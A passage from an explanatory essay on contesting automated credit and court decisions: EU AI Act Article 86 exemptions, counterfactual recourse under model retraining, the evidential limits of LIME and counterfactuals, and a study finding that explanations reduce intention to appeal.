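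An applicant who relied on Article 86 today could still face objections. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that its credit model does not yet count as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every bank from Article 86 for the credit models it uses now. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because its stated purpose in the regulation is to give providers of these systems enough time. For now, the GDPR and the consumer credit rules are a safer basis for a refused applicant's request.

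### Advice on what to change

An applicant who accepts the refusal may want to know how to get a loan next time. Researchers call this recourse, and counterfactuals have been the standard way to provide it since Wachter and colleagues' 2017 work. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give the example of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. They also discuss the argument that people can plan their lives only if they know how to avoid unfavourable decisions.

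The advice is useless if the person can't follow it. A program can exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger, but it may still suggest a higher income to someone who can't work longer hours because they care for a relative. Huang and Grote therefore discuss the case for offering several options that suit people's preferences about time and cost.

The advice can also stop working when the bank updates its model. Under the example bank's original formula, the applicant who earned 30,000, had missed two payments and had spent four years in the same job scored 2, one point too few. The bank says that an income of 35,000 would have been enough. A year later the applicant earns 35,000 in the same job, which would score 7 − 6 + 2.5 = 3.5 under the original formula. But the bank has retrained its model on newer loans, and each missed payment now subtracts 3.5 points instead of 3. The applicant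 scores 7 − 7 + 2.5 = 2.5, and the bank refuses the loan again.

The bank could have recommended an income of 40,000, which would pass under either formula, but the applicant would then have to earn more. It could also promise to honour its advice for a year, but it would have to lend to some people whom its new model rates as too risky.

Even advice that gets a loan approved may not make the applicant more likely to repay it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes successful recourse as changing both the decision and the outcome, so that the bank approves the loan and the borrower repays it. If a model happens to favour people who apply at midday, an applicant can follow advice to apply then without becoming more likely to repay.

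### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Recourse assumes that the bank was right to refuse. An applicant who thinks it was wrong needs evidence to challenge the decision, and Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help with this too. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and similar methods can't provide enough evidence, even if the applicant has sound intuitions about lending.

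In one example, LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, which seems backwards. Suppose the bank lends only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and its model gives the applicant a 60% chance of repaying £10,000 and a 62% chance of repaying £12,000. If a larger loan is never easier to repay, at least one of these estimates is wrong. But the true chances might be 60% and 58%, in which case the bank was right to refuse.

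A counterfactual has a similar weakness. It might show that the bank would have approved someone almost identical to the applicant. If both people should get the same decision, the bank is wrong about one of them, but its mistake may be that it would approve the other person. Different decisions may also be justified, for example if the applicant is 17 and the other person is 18.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which a model's decision almost always stays the same. At best, these explanations show that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models make such mistakes, so this is weak evidence against any particular decision.

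Three kinds of evidence could overturn a refusal. The simplest is an error in the applicant's data. If one of the two missed payments on the applicant's record belongs to another customer with the same name, the score should be 5 instead of 2, and the bank can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model. To make this case, the applicant needs to see the data and rerun the model with the corrected entry.

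Another kind is relevant information that the model ignores, such as a wealthy relative's agreement to guarantee the applicant's loan.

The third is disagreement among equally good models. A bank's choice of model depends partly on arbitrary settings, such as the random numbers used in training. Suppose it trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 would refuse the applicant while 30 would approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so one picked at random has at least a 30% chance of getting this applicant wrong.

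But a particular refusal does not necessarily have at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the 30 models that would approve are mistaken, and the bank's model is not one of them. The disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the case, but not enough to reverse the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people already have some legal rights to all three kinds of evidence under EU law. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling supports this most clearly for data errors, because the Court confirmed that people must be able to check their personal data. The Court also said the right to an explanation is mainly meant to help people contest decisions, but its example of a possibly sufficient explanation was close to a counterfactual. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, a company could give an explanation that satisfies the law but gives the applicant little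 basis for a challenge.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) extends Rudin's objection to legal challenges, where someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation rather than the model itself. A counterfactual that the bank has confirmed by running its own model avoids this problem.

Defenders of explanations can reply that a decision may be unacceptable even if the prediction behind it is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about a bank's principles and consider only whether it applied them correctly. If a counterfactual shows that a refusal depended on race, the applicant can challenge it as discrimination without proving that they would have repaid the loan.

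Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or calculations. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own changes on the model, which they think would work better. For example, an applicant who suspected the bank's hidden penalty for one neighbourhood could find strong evidence of it with a single query. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this kind of access.

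Applicants are well placed to ask such questions because they know their own circumstances and have a strong reason to look for mistakes. But they see only their own case, and people with little time or confidence may never ask. Huang and Grote point out that the person challenging a decision has to find the error, whereas developers and the organisations using a model must show that it is reliable.

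### Explanations and the decision to appeal

An explanation can also affect whether people challenge a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation, according to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource.

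Explanations raised people's confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. They also lowered people's intention to appeal:

| Explanation | Intention to appeal (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI worked | 4.46 |
| How it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

The researchers think that explanations make the process seem fairer and so more legitimate. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that an explanation shows people that the court respects their need to understand the decision. If the researchers are right, fewer appeals are a good sign, because people who believe they had a fair hearing have less reason to appeal, and hopeless appeals cost them money and delay other cases.

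A less favourable reading is that explanations discourage people from appealing when they should. A general explanation of how an AI works tells people very little about whether the ruling against them was right, yet it lowered their intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the specific recommendation. People may have responded more to the courtesy of being given an explanation than to its content, as they did with the empty explanations in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app.

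The participants had nothing at stake, and people who had actually lost a case might be harder to placate. The participants' average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale even when they were given an explanation. But it is hard to choose between the two readings mainly because the reported results do not separate correct rulings from wrong ones.

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal without an explanation. Two different explanations could each reduce the total from 500 appeals to 400:

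| | Appeals by wrongly refused applicants | Appeals by rightly refused applicants | Wrong refusals nobody appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Explanation that only reassures | 40 | 360 | 60 |
| Explanation that helps expose mistakes | 70 | 330 | 30 |

A bank that counted only appeals would think the two kinds of explanation were equally successful. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right that common explanations rarely show whether a decision was wrong, the bank is more likely to have the reassuring kind. To find out, it could give explanations to a random half of refused applicants and have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of refusals from both halves, including some nobody appealed.
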